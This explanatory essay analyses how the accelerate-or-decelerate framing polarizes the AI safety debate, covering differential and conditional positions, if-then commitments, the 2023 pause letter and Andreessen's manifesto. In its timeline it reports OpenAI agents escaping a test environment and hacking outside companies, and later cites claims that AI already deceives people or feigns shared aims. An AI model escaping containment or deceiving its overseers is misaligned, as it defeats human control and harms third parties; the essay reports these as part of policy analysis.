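# How the accelerate-or-decelerate framing polarizes the debate on AI safety

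## The dispute over how fast AI should advance

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, researchers, campaigners and governments have argued in public about how fast AI should advance. Journalists and politicians often divide the participants into two camps. Accelerationists think AI should advance as fast as possible. People who want AI slowed, or who think it may end in catastrophe, are called "doomers" or "decels", mostly by their opponents. Some prominent people fit neither camp, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

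Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing accidents and misuse has time to keep up. He called this pacing and said it does not mean halting training or technical progress. That month the news agency AFP named him the leading doomer inside the industry in a guide to the debate, published by eNCA as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Nine days later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described a memo circulating in the White House. In it, a political adviser to President Trump wrote that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to AI safety research, "built the AI-doom pipeline", and placed Amodei at the movement's foundation. Amodei denies being a member.

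In 2025 Dario Amodei told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that being called a doomer made him angry, because his father had died in 2006 of an illness that was then fatal in half of cases and became 95% curable within four years. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported that in the same interview Amodei called the claim of some doomers that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". People who want a pause also disagree with him. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a research group, that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown.

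Amodei's account of himself may be shaped by his interests as the head of a company, and critics have questioned his motives. AFP noted the charge of hypocrisy, since Anthropic builds the technology he warns about, and a spokesperson for the chipmaker Nvidia accused him of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. Whatever his motives, he proposes slowing AI development without stopping it, and he expects enormous benefits from the technology. His view on speed doesn't explain why he in particular got the label, since Curi and Caputo report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slowing down. Their sources said Trump's allies picked out Amodei partly because of his politics.

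Other people have had the same trouble with the labels. In an August 2023 post reprinted by Dazed (2023), Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days that November, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. E/acc stands for effective accelerationism, an online movement. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) supports pacing from an accelerationist starting point, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

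### What frontier AI is and why its speed matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models with a program that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its output. More computing power, more data and a larger model bring fairly predictable gains, a pattern researchers call the scaling laws. Up to a point, a company can therefore make faster progress by spending more money. AI now also helps speed up its own development. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls AI helping to build its successors recursive self-improvement, and he fears that it could outpace people's ability to understand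 and control the results.

"Speed" in this dispute mostly means how quickly new models surpass old ones. How quickly hospitals or schools adopt existing models is a separate matter, and a person can want slow development and fast adoption.

Advocates of speed argue that if AI will bring cures, each year of delay means deaths that could have been prevented. Amodei drew this lesson from his father's illness. Money is also at stake, as Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress depends on a surge of investment, that a pause would frighten investors away, and that restarting would be hard. The writer accepts a good part of what the doomers believe, including that AI poses a moderate risk to human existence, but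 considers never building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to be worse.

The case for slowing AI depends on how people would use the extra time. Amodei thinks that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers spent it on safety. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had then. Other advocates want time for the public to decide. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, should set the pace.

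Both sides of the dispute cite rivalry with China. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear Chinese developers would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) draws the opposite conclusion and wants the two countries to treat safety as a shared priority. He sits on the board of a campaign-funding group that supports AI guardrails. Lifland accepts that the US lead is short and concludes that a long slowdown requires a deal with China.

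### Who argues about speed

AI companies both build the technology and warn about it. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They wrote that competition prevents any one company from slowing down by itself. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone loses ground. Some executives disagree. AFP counts Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips the industry depends on, in the "go-faster camp".

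Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under human control and what happens if that fails. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, led the warnings that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. These researchers agree that the risk deserves attention but disagree about its size and the remedy, as Lifland's quarrel with Amodei shows.

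Michaël Trazzi's group Stop the AI Race, which campaigns for a pause, marched on the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. According to Futurism, Trazzi told reporters that AI able to automate AI research could lead to human extinction. Campaigners disagree about tactics. According to Fortune (2026), the founders of Stop AI were former members of Pause AI, which had expelled them because they favoured illegal civil disobedience.

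The accelerationists include venture capitalists with influence in the White House, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. AFP says they oppose regulation and accuse doomers of fronting for companies that want rules to crush their rivals. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up programme Y Combinator, stresses that small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety rules. Someone with no opinion on how fast AI should advance could share his concern about who pays for regulation.

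Critics concerned with present harms mostly argue about biased policing and hiring software, surveillance, badly paid workers and the market power of a few firms, rather than how fast AI should advance. A 2023 essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, called them reformers and listed them alongside doomsayers and "warriors", who argue in terms of national security. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making, objects that talk of superintelligence treats technical progress as inevitable, when it should be treated as one of several outcomes that policy can promote or avoid. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) focuses on the industry's concentrated power. Relations between these critics and safety researchers are often bad. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes disputes between the two communities that sometimes end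 in personal and very public confrontations, so at least one bitter divide in the debate is not about speed.

Governments regulate AI, buy it and compete over it, and they do not hold a single position on it. Trump's allies attacked Amodei in the same year that, according to Axios, a new Anthropic model pushed the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill. McQue (2026), writing for NPR in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, states that the battle is "not a clash between two opposing sides".

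### Terms for describing the dispute

To *frame* an issue is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (Entman, 1993), and so to suggest what the problem is, who caused it and what people should do about it. If a town plans a cycle lane, for example, one newspaper might present it as the loss of forty parking spaces and another as a safe route to school. Both descriptions are true, but they encourage readers to blame different people and vote differently. The *accelerate-or-decelerate frame* presents AI policy as a single choice between faster and slower development.

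A *countermovement* is an organised movement that forms to oppose the claims of an earlier one. In American gun policy, for example, gun-control and gun-rights groups campaign against each other. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 55 such groups, found that both sides grow during policy fights and that the side with steadier revenue keeps growing for longer.

*Crowding out* happens when a position loses speakers, coverage or influence because the debate is between two other positions. For example, suppose a family is arguing over whether to holiday at the seaside or in the mountains. An aunt would prefer a city if the fares came down, but she gives up after trying three times to mention it, even though nobody has refuted her.

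Polarization has three meanings here:

- *Issue polarization* is the movement of opinions on a question towards two opposed ends. In spring most residents of a street want a speed limit of about 30 miles an hour, and by autumn half want 20 and half want 40.
- *Affective polarization* is growing dislike between two camps, whether or not their opinions differ more. Supporters of two football clubs in one city can come to loathe each other while wanting exactly the same things from football.
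- *Perceived polarization* is how far apart people believe the camps to be, which can exceed the real distance. One flatmate likes the heating at 19 degrees and the other at 21, and each is convinced that the other wants a sauna or an icebox.

Researchers often measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) applied this to single issues by taking each person's warmth towards people who shared their position and subtracting their warmth towards people who did not. Among 1,800 Americans, the gap averaged about 47 points. It does not measure how far apart the two groups' opinions were.

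Issue, affective and perceived polarization can change independently, as an invented example shows. A hundred people say how fast AI should advance, on a scale from 0 (stop) to 10 (full speed). Half answer 4 and half answer 6. A year later, everyone's answer is the same, but each half's warmth towards the other has dropped from 60 to 20, and each half now guesses that the other would answer with an extreme, 0 or 10. Issue polarization has not changed, but affective and perceived polarization have risen sharply. The two halves are still only two points apart, but someone judging by the tone of the debate might conclude that compromise had become impossible.

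*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) models voters as points on a line, with a boundary that divides them into two groups, and assumes that each voter feels some animosity towards the other group. Average animosity rises if opinions spread away from the boundary, but it can also rise when opinions shift in other ways. The model also covers voters who care about two issues, one on which their views are close and one on which they are far apart. When the divisive issue becomes more prominent and views on the other are similar enough, the electorate becomes more polarized and more hostile, even if nobody has changed their mind. If the model describes AI politics at all, a shift of attention from, say, independent safety testing to the speed of AI development could have that effect, provided people disagree less about testing. Evidence from real debates is needed to confirm this.

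### From the pause letter to December 2026

Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) covers two other documents from 2023, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and a one-sentence statement, signed by Altman and others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within days. Amodei and Huang quarrelled publicly over regulation and chip exports in 2025. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, and on 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI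 agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. The employees' petition came next. In September Amodei published his essay on pacing, and later that month Presidents Trump and Xi met to discuss AI policy. In early October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach", as Stan reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November, after that month's US midterm elections, and Lifland replied on 1 December.

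### What would count as crowding out

Two kinds of position do not fit naturally on a line from slow to fast. A *differential position* holds that some technologies, such as defences and safety methods, should advance faster than others. A *conditional position* holds that development should continue or stop depending on a stated test, event or agreement. People who hold such views sometimes feel that the accelerate-or-decelerate frame crowds them out. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* expresses a wish for a way to ask for more guardrails without seeming to demand that the government lock down AI research. That complaint is about being misunderstood, and a misunderstood position may still have advocates and influence.

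Stronger evidence that the accelerate-or-decelerate framing crowds out conditional proposals would be a change over time or a difference between settings. For example, conditional proposals might receive a smaller share of coverage where the two labels become common. Speakers might drop their conditions and join a camp, or stop speaking. Legislators might abandon a bill they had supported once it became associated with one side. In an experiment, people who read about the dispute as fast against slow might be less willing to choose a conditional option than people who read about it in other terms.

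The claim that the framing crowds out conditional proposals would be weaker if such proposals gained signatories, coverage or legal force while the labels were most common, or if survey respondents who knew the labels well still chose a conditional answer. The petition and the "warring camps" headlines of 2026 appeared within months of each other, which already makes it hard to believe that the framing silences every such proposal. Hostility between the camps would not settle the question, since people who despise each other can still listen to a third suggestion. Some proposals also lose support for reasons unrelated to the framing, which does not count as crowding out. A government may find a proposal too expensive or impossible to verify, or critics may judge it too weak, as Lifland judges Amodei's.

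## What differential and conditional positions say

Differential positions are much older than the argument about AI. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that an early example may have been Mohism, a school of thought in Warring States China. The Mohists tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also helped cities under attack and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical. They wanted defence to get ahead of attack, so it would not make sense to describe them as simply for or against faster military technology.

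### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the idea its modern name, *differential technological development*. Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom doubted that anyone could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. Because people can still influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines,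 antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

In 2002, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could go extinct, but he also wanted superintelligence early. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help them build defences against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The differential principle therefore led him to favour faster AI, while people who worry about AI now use the same principle to argue for slowing it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of the idea, and wonders whether such judgements follow whichever danger people happen to be discussing.

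Nielsen's main objection is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. A missile shield protects its owner, but many analysts thought the one Ronald Reagan proposed would make the United States more likely to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who denies it to the other side. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft are easy to classify, but Bostrom introduced the term for the long-run effects of new technologies, which are hard to classify. Funders already choose projects on this basis, so a wrong classification could do real damage. Nielsen doesn't abandon the idea, but he wants independent people to keep re-checking what qualifies.

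He also notes that supporters of the idea, like accelerationists, assume that the cure for technology is more technology, which shifts power towards the people who build it.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues take climate policy as their model, since low-emission technologies can displace polluting ones if they arrive in time. They consider how a whole group of technologies affects a specific risk, and would advance defensive, safety and substitute technologies ahead of those that increase it. In research on dangerous viruses, the technologies to advance might be a vaccine, better laboratory containment and a harmless virus that scientists could study instead. The approach works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

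The original abstract of *Differential technology development* presented a "principle" of responsible innovation. By December 2023 the paper more cautiously called it a "consideration", one lens for generating options that officials should then weigh more broadly. The paper had also changed "delay" to "delay or halt", so a person can hold a differential position and still want some technologies stopped.

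### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published his own version, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with the accelerationists that delaying technology in general by even a decade would do enormous harm, but he thought that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. He called his philosophy d/acc, a play on e/acc in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, remarked that the position is not solely "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

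Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, gave a more exact criterion for which technologies people should build. They should make defence easier relative to attack without handing more power to central authorities. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. He argued that removing any one part of d/acc produces a different position. Without the emphasis on defence, it becomes a decentralised e/acc, with no answer to the danger when attack is easy. Without decentralisation, it becomes safety through central control, and he fears that the central authority may itself be the source of danger. Without acceleration, it becomes an attempt to hold technology back, which he expects to fail because whoever cheats will get ahead. Two of these three alternatives also favour acceleration, so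 rating positions only by the speed they favour would not distinguish those two from d/acc.

Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling. AI safety researchers told him that building defences would be a fine plan if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be only three years away. In that case, they said, people must slow the bad as well as speed up the good. In reply, he first proposed legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. He also suggested making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it.

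If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would favour a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needed new signatures every week to keep the hardware running. The signatures would come from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Those bodies could not approve one machine without approving all the others, which would make it hard to exempt an army. Developers would lose little until the critical moment. Buterin admits that liability and the pause are both stopgaps, since a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Somebody who knew only that his slogan contains the word "acceleration" would badly misjudge his position.

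The soft pause also raises the question of who decides when the moment has come. Buterin and the blogger Scott Alexander argued mainly over this question in the autumn of 2026, after Alexander criticised the SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") strategy, in which employees who think their AI company is endangering the world leave and warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out that Alexander still supports a global pause and objects only to making unilateral stopping the main or sole demand.

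Alexander wants to keep a fallback, which he calls plan C, in case a global pause fails. Safety-minded companies would build the largest lead they could, pause near the point of danger, work on making their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as the plan of the nationalists who want their own side to win the race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would rather spread defensive capacity widely and give more people access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A reporter could fairly quote Alexander in favour of stopping AI or racing ahead, depending on which plan the interview covered.

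### Capability and safety as two rates

A small model can show what a speed score leaves out. Suppose that AI capability improves at a rate *c* and safety at a rate *s*, both in points per year. Safety here includes defences against misuse as well as methods for keeping AI under control. No such common unit exists, so the numbers are only an illustration. Capability starts 10 points ahead of safety, and the gap changes by *c* − *s* each year. Four people want the following:

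| Preferred policy | *c* | *s* | Speed score | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast capability, little safety work | 10 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Fast capability, faster safety | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Slow both | 4 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Slow capability, raise safety | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

A journalist who records only *c* gives the last two people the same score of 4, though one would let the gap grow to 25 points and the other would close it. The two people who would close the gap score 10 and 4, so they probably get opposite labels. Any two pairs of rates with the same *c* get the same score, whatever their values of *s*, so nobody can recover *s* from the score.

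The model treats *c* and *s* as independent, but they may not be. Safety researchers need capable models to study, as Amodei argues. Safety work can also speed up capability. For example, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their behaviour, which OpenAI later used to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT.

Suppose safety always rose in fixed proportion to capability, so that *s* = *kc* with *k* fixed at 0.5. Ten points of capability would then bring five points of safety, whether they took one year or ten. At any given level of capability, the gap between the two would be the same however fast AI had developed. Slowing down would postpone the danger without reducing it. The journalist could also record only *c*, since *s* could be calculated from it.

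Differential positions therefore depend on the belief that people can change *k*, for example by moving staff, money and computing power from capability to safety. Someone who thinks *k* barely changes has a good reason to reject them. Whether it changes is a question about how research works, and evidence could settle it. The case for pacing also depends on *k*, because a slowdown helps only if researchers get more safety work done for each step in capability.

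### If-then commitments and company thresholds

Someone with a conditional position may have no preferred speed until a particular fact about the world is known. The best-known version is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky (2024) described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. A company or government promises that if an AI model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to block such answers and guard the model against theft. In another piece that December, Karnofsky included a promise to delay if needed. His stated aim was to prepare for risks without unnecessarily slowing new technology, so the same commitment allows for delay and gives a reason to avoid it when it isn't needed.

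Karnofsky thought such commitments could get around the polarized question of whether major AI risks are imminent. People who disagree about that can still agree on what should happen if a dangerous capability appears. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano, the evaluation group METR and the UK government, among others.

By September 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would produce similar ones. The frameworks were voluntary, and companies have since loosened some of them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026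 it dropped that unilateral pledge and began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In both cases the company's restraint came to depend on its competitors as well as on its own test results.

*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its June 2026 warning, said a slowdown would probably be good if it could be achieved. This would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein notes that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, whose agreement he considers indispensable. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan that recommends a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, under which companies would continue towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead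 of a single year.

Critics of conditional positions doubt that anyone will stop once the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, lists conditions a careful person might have written in 2020, such as AI that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. The post argues that AI has already met or nearly met these conditions, so companies should pause now. Another LessWrong post, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, proposes a treaty with if-then commitments, and a reader replied that this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, also recommends a conditional treaty and reports researchers' complaints that current efforts rely too heavily on voluntary promises. A treaty could stop a company from rewriting its own threshold, but governments would still have to agree on a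 test and enforce the result.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories, who ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably and strong public support for it.

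The Statement is a conditional position, although reports that mention only the prohibition make it look like a demand to stop for good. Its default is the opposite of the one in most company frameworks. A company with an if-then commitment continues until a test reveals a dangerous capability, while the signatories want developers to stop until scientists and the public are satisfied. If evaluators can't tell whether a system is safe, a rule that takes effect only after a clear failure lets the developer continue, whereas the Statement would keep the prohibition in place. A company can reduce this difference by treating doubt as a failure, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

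The Statement's conditions are also harder to check than a laboratory test. It does not specify how broad the consensus must be or how to measure public support. Two people could sign it even if one expects the prohibition to end in five years and the other expects it never to end.

### Two people with the same rule

Suppose Ana and Ben both hold the rule "continue if the AI passes the test, else stop", where continuing means a speed of 10 and stopping means a speed of 0. Someone who thinks the AI will fail with probability *p* expects a speed of 10 × (1 − *p*). Ana puts *p* at 10%, so she expects a speed of 9. Ben puts it at 80%, so he expects a speed of 2.

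If a pollster asks how fast AI should advance and Ana and Ben answer with these numbers, Ana looks like an accelerationist and Ben like a decel. Yet both would sign the same agreement, and they would want the same speed once the test result came in. Carla would refuse to sign, because she wants a speed of 2 whatever the test shows. The pollster groups her with Ben, but he wants 10 if the AI passes and 0 if it fails, so she disagrees with him either way.

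The example assumes that Ana and Ben trust the test completely. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and that Ana's 10% and Ben's 80% are their estimates, before the test, of the probability that the system is dangerous. The table uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show what each should believe after the result.

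| Probability that the system is dangerous | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 80% |
| After it fails | 50% | 97% |
| After it passes | 1% | 31% |

Ana now has reason to complain that half of all alarms would be false, and Ben has reason to oppose full speed even after a pass. Both might refuse the agreement until someone offers a better test. Karnofsky's hope that people can agree on rules without agreeing about the risk is therefore most realistic where tests are reliable. A conditional agreement based on poor tests would not remove the disagreement that the labels reflect.

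### When a single scale is a fair summary

A single scale summarises a debate well when people's actual positions fall along it. In the two-rate model, this happens if almost everyone who wants slower capability wants the same amount of safety work. A reporter who knows a person's *c* can then guess *s* with little error. Conditional positions also fit the scale if people are nearly certain how the test will turn out. Someone who thinks the test is 99% likely to fail holds a conditional position, but in practice will push for a stop.

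Bostrom, Buterin and Alexander do not fit the accelerate-or-decelerate framing, but all three have published long essays on the subject and may be unlike most people who argue about AI. A researcher who wanted to know how common such views are would need to ask people separately about the speed of capability development, about safety, and about what they would do after a given test result, then check how well their answers about speed predict their other answers.

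Some decisions also have no second dimension. If a legislature votes on an unconditional six-month pause, Ana and Ben have to answer yes or no, and a newspaper that reports them on opposite sides of that vote is correct.

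## How a policy dispute is framed as two sides

Before the Gulf War of 1991, American politicians debated whether to respond to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait by going to war at once or by imposing sanctions and probably going to war later. Entman observed that they had tacitly agreed not to argue for other options, such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not consider those options newsworthy, so few members of the public supported them and politicians felt no pressure to discuss them. A reporter could cover both sides of that debate fairly and still leave out a third possibility.

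Researchers look for this kind of narrowing by asking what a writer treats as the problem and the remedy. The pause letter of March 2023, the best-known call to slow AI down, is useful to compare with Marc Andreessen's manifesto of that October, the best-known call to speed it up.

### Questions to ask of a text

Entman's definition of a frame gives a reader four questions to ask about a text: what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or praise, and what the remedy is. American reporters who used the Cold War frame, for example, treated a foreign civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended that the United States support the other side. One sentence may answer several of these questions, though many sentences answer none. The reader also notes stock phrases and anything the writer leaves out.

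To show how much description matters, Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they said that 400 would die under it, only 22% chose it.

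Sociologists who study protest also ask why people who agree with a text would act on it. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) describe three tasks for activists. *Diagnostic framing* identifies a problem and assigns blame, *prognostic framing* proposes a solution and a plan to achieve it, and *motivational framing* gives people a reason to join in.

Benford found that activists in the American campaign for nuclear disarmament gave four kinds of reason for taking part: the problem is severe, it is urgent, action can work, and taking part is right. These reasons can undermine one another. The more the activists stressed the severity and urgency of the threat, the less they felt able to do about it, and they compensated by appealing to duty. Benford and Snow report that how a group diagnoses a problem tends to limit which solutions it finds reasonable. Someone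 who has decided that the problem with AI is the speed of its development will mostly consider remedies that change that speed.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is less than two pages long, opens by warning that AI able to compete with humans can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". It attributes the problem to an "out-of-control race" between AI labs to build systems that even their creators cannot understand or reliably control. It then asks four questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation, before making the moral judgement that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

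"Pause Giant AI Experiments" says that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks will be manageable, and that the larger a system's potential effects, the more confidence they should have. It then asks labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs won't do so quickly, it says, governments should impose a moratorium.

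During the pause proposed in the letter, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Researchers would work on making existing systems safer and more accurate. The letter also calls on developers and policymakers to "dramatically accelerate" the governance of AI, including new regulators, legal liability and public money for safety research. It states that it is not asking for a pause on AI development in general. The letter therefore contains both a conditional position and a differential one.

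"Pause Giant AI Experiments" urges readers to act by quoting OpenAI's remark that at some point it may be important to get independent review and limit the growth of computing power, and replying, "That point is now." As evidence that a pause can work, the letter says that society has paused other dangerous technologies, and a footnote lists human cloning among them.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" is much clearer about its demand for a six-month pause than about its condition that systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter names no test for safety and does not say who would judge the result. Because the title and the six-month figure both concern the pause, a journalist in a hurry could easily report the letter as only a demand to slow down.

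The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) acknowledges that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", so a signature is weak evidence that someone agreed with the letter's condition as well as its demand for a pause.

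### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is about technology in general and has only a few paragraphs on AI. It begins, "We are being lied to." Andreessen sees stagnation as the problem and blames it on a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades. He believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and describes deaths as a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was kept from existing. His remedy is free markets and accelerationism, which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development.

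| | Pause letter | Manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Powerful AI that nobody can reliably control | Stagnation, and deaths that AI could have prevented |
| Cause | A race between labs, with too little planning | A long campaign against technology |
| Moral judgement | Unelected tech leaders should not decide | Preventing life-saving AI is a form of murder |
| Remedy | Pause the largest training runs, speed up safety work and governance | Free markets and deliberate acceleration |
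| Why act now | AI is already becoming competitive with humans | "It's time to build" |
| Why action can work | Society has paused other technologies | Technology has solved earlier problems, such as darkness and pandemics |
| Why action is right | Everyone has a stake in these decisions | Advancing technology is one of the most virtuous things people can do |
| When a different speed would be right | Once there is well-justified confidence in safety | Never stated |

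The letter and Andreessen both assume that AI is extraordinarily powerful, that people can change how fast it develops, and that the wrong speed would be a catastrophe. The letter warns that haste could cost humanity control of its civilisation, while Andreessen warns that delay will kill people whom AI could have saved. Both also complain that the wrong people hold power without having been elected, though Andreessen means credentialed experts. These shared assumptions make it easy to place them at opposite ends of a single scale.

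The letter and Andreessen's manifesto treat opponents differently. The letter blames a race and describes no rival camp, while the manifesto has a section called "The Enemy". Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people", but he also describes deceleration as part of a "nihilistic wish", fashionable among elites, for "more suffering and death". He writes that people who hold such ideas suffer from resentment and need help to escape. Benford and Snow call this kind of writing boundary framing or adversarial framing, because it divides the participants into good and evil. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* traced the language to the e/acc movement, which casts the dispute as good accelerationists against evil "decels". Andreessen's list of patron saints begins with two of the movement's pseudonymous leaders.

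Andreessen never mentions the letter or any test that AI might pass or fail. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) interprets him as arguing against any pause that would lead to deaths. He comes closest to answering the letter's condition when he attacks the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence it is safe. He thinks this rule would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire.

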